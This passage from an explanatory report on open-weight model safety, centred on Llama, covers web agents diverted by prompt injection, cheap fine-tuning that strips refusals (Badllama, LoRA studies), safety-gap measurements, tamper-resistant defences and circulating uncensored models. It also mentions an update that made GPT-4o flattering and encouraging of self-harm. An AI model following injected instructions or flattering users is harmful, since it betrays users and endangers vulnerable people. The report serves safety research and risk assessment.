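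The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 17% to 86% of the tests, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many clicked the wrong things or drifted back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was the most easily diverted and the most successful at finishing the attacks. If agents become more competent without becoming harder to fool, this accidental protection will disappear.

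When GPT-4o read pages as text, a warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced the rate of diversion from 32% to 17%. WASP tested agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it doesn't measure how well Llama or its filters would do. Its results still strengthen the case for filters, because the agents were easy to divert even when their developers had trained them to give web pages less authority than the user.

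### Filters that a user can leave out

The results so far apply to deployers who want protection. In *Llama Protections*, Meta advises them to combine its tools with other safeguards, since no single one prevents every risk. A company that does this, tests the filters on its own traffic and limits what its assistant can do should be considerably safer than one that relies on Llama's refusals.

The protection LlamaFirewall provides doesn't depend on open weights. Sahana Chennabasappa, its lead author, told Help Net Security that it works with any AI system, "open or closed", that lets developers add security mechanisms.

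Meta has trained some resistance to prompt injection into its newer models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists resistance to indirect prompt injection among the model's safety policies. This protection is part of the weights, so developers get it even if they never install a filter. Meta released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and that licence doesn't require developers to install a filter.

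Someone who runs Llama privately to get harmful answers will leave out Llama Guard, so its 86% reduction in violations doesn't apply. The only safeguard left is the refusals trained into the weights.

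## What happens to the safeguards once weights are public

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it about weapons, fraud and hacking. Safety training comes later and makes a comparatively small adjustment to the same weights so that the model declines to use some of that knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can adjust them again.

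Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems could do for attackers. His group retrained Llama 2 to stop refusing requests, and he described the results in a podcast interview, Filan's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). He thought the retraining had removed a shallow habit rather than taught the model anything new, because the altered model would answer questions on subjects that the new training examples never mentioned. Filan asked why refusals take so much work to train if they are so shallow. Ladish said he didn't fully understand it, but he guessed that the developer has to cover every language and format in which someone might ask, whereas the person undoing the work only has to return the model to something it already does well.

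### How cheap removal became

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model to undo its safety training, using one GPU and less than $200. The resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful instructions on two tests and kept its general abilities.

By July 2024, removing the safety training took minutes. In *Badllama 3*, also from Palisade, Volkov (2024) did it in one minute for Llama 3 8B and 30 minutes for the 70B model, on a single GPU. Even with slower, standard methods, removing it from the 70B model cost less than $2.50. The models' scores on exam-style tests stayed almost the same. The change also fits into a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of Llama, so only one person has to do the work.

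Volkov's measure of harm is based on whether the model tries to answer, so, as he points out, a model that wrote gibberish could also score well. He judged the quality of the answers only by eye. His paper is good evidence of what it costs to remove refusals, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the resulting model is.

Llama 3.3's safeguards seem to have held up no better. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that researchers used purpose-built tools to bypass the safeguards of both Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3.

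### The safety gap

To find out how dangerous an altered model is, a tester has to measure both its knowledge and how readily it provides that knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this for Llama 3 models with one billion to 405 billion parameters.

They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology whose questions are harmless in themselves. They measured willingness by asking openly dangerous questions about biological weapons and counting how many the model answered instead of refusing. They multiplied the share of test questions answered correctly by the share of dangerous questions answered to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between a model's score with its safeguards and without them.

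Knowledge rose with size, from about 55% correct answers for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals barely changed these figures but made the models far more willing to answer dangerous questions. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of them, while altered ones answered up to 95%. At a 95% answer rate, the smallest model would score 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and the largest 0.81. With refusals in place, every model scored below 0.05 except Llama 3.3 70B, which answered far more of the dangerous questions even before it was altered.

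Testing only the released versions would have made the 405B model look about as safe as one with a four-hundredth of its parameters.

The trend is more reliable than the scores. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate the danger, because a model can be willing to answer a dangerous question and still get it wrong. Multiple-choice tests also overstate what weak models know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, so the smallest Llama's 55% isn't evidence of much expertise.

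Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that a company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, just by finetuning it on harmless data. A bank that adapts Llama to its own documents would therefore need to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

### Judging a release by the altered model

Ladish and Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, both argue that a developer can't count on safeguards in public weights, because anyone can remove them cheaply. The developer also can't take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b,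 an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

The critics conclude that a developer should base release decisions on what the model can do after someone has altered it. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that a realistic red team therefore needs access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires malicious finetuning.

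In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, a post announcing the 2023 paper, Ladish's group encouraged Meta to reconsider publishing its powerful models. By contrast, Casper, who works on making open-weight models safer, thinks it is hard to overstate the benefits of open weights, which spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research.

Ladish acknowledged that although his altered Llama 2 would answer any question, it was "just not that smart" and so wasn't much help with many tasks. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. If Llama 3 gave the volunteers in Meta's uplift trials its full help and they still gained little, removing its refusals wouldn't have made it much more dangerous.

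Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should look at marginal risk rather than everything a model is willing to say. Ladish accepts this test, and told Filan that the difference doesn't matter if an answer takes five seconds to find on Google and two to get from Llama. But he complained that a Stanford policy paper making this case left out the most important question of what happens as people build much more capable, autonomous systems on open weights.

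Andrew Ng, who writes a newsletter on AI, has a different reply to the critics, arguing in The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make cyber defence easier. His example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its 2026 break-in. According to Forkast, the investigators had about 17,000 logged attacker actions to analyse. In another Batch letter, *open models open harnesses open security*, Ng reports hearing from several security officers who were frustrated that closed models refused to help them.

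This benefit exists because no company can stop the model from answering, which is also what worries the critics. One break-in isn't enough to show whether attackers or defenders gain more from that. Companies with closed models could solve part of Ng's problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted one, but nobody can take an altered open model away from an attacker.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

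If a developer could train refusals that survived further training, much of the critics' argument would no longer hold. Researchers measure progress towards this by how many steps, or small updates to the weights, a defence withstands during an attack. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences of these kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

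TAR is a method designed to make safeguards in open weights resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later studies found it resisted finetuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own experiments because it was delicate and took a lot of computing power.

Results like these are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models with a common set of nine attacks to make results easier to compare. *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) examines why defences against malicious finetuning erode as training continues.

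O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, including a good deal of harmless biology. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

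The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

Even so, 10,000 steps isn't a great obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They think the attacker's harder problem may be finding good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless substitutes for hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

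A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it, such as a scientific paper. An additional defence reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood finetuning and supplied documents together. However, an attacker who already has the right papers may have less need for the model.

Filtering seems less promising against hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about computers. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, the risk for which the 2026 evidence on open models is strongest.

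### Testing the worst case before release

In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of the kind the critics want. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open releases for estimating harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, because refusal rates describe only the version the developer released. They cite the Llama 3 paper as an example, which is a little unfair to Meta, because its uplift trials measured how much the model helped people.

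Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss but could retrain it. They trained one version of gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing while keeping its general abilities, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level. The retrained version was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but often by a small margin.

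Retraining made little difference on the hacking tests. The original model hadn't refused any of them, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that an attacker could not raise the model to the company's "high" level. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

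OpenAI had also tried a mild form of data filtering, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. This had no clear effect, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but it suggests that a developer can't assume its filter worked without testing the finished model.

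OpenAI may have underestimated the worst case, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small advances could still bring open models to a dangerous level.

Meta doesn't appear to have published a comparable test for any Llama model. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial finetuning before release. Dombrowski and colleagues believed Meta had tested Llama for weapons risks without trying to remove its safeguards. The closest published work is probably the Llama 3 phishing test, which used versions trained to comply with harmful requests. It covered one fairly modest danger, and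 Meta didn't report training the model to be as good at phishing as possible.

Meta should have such results for Muse Spark Open, since its 2026 framework calls for them, but it hadn't published the full evaluation report when it released the model.

### Altered models in circulation

Many people have removed safeguards from open models and shared the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 altered models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 57% of the altered models were based on Western developers' models, and Llama accounted for roughly half of those, or about 30% of the total. The share of new entries based on Chinese models grew from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half.

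People published about 89 altered models a month before a tool that automates the work came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The copies also make it harder to withdraw a model. One account that had published 936 altered models disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate elsewhere.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, while Casper's figure of about 7,000 came from searching the site for two common labels. Of the 11,598, 2,820 use the Llama architecture, more than any other, though some may not come from Meta's weights because other developers use the same architecture. Models with these labels don't necessarily answer every request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

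It is harder to find out what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend one, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses, and general chatbots were the largest group overall. An AI model classified the projects, and no human checked its accuracy. It is also unclear from the count whether the malicious tools work, how many people use them or whether they have harmed anyone.

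The best-documented harm involves image generators, not language models like Llama. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, describes altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Casper quotes the Internet Watch Foundation as explaining that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, with little chance of moderation or detection. This is the kind of misuse critics of open weights fear, but it provides little evidence about how much language models help with hacking or weapons.

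Misuse of Llama would be difficult to count because Meta has no record of what someone does with the model on a private computer. The evidence has to come from what people publish or what investigators find. Even then, the model's origin may be unclear. Casper and colleagues list tracing an altered model back to its original among the field's unsolved problems.
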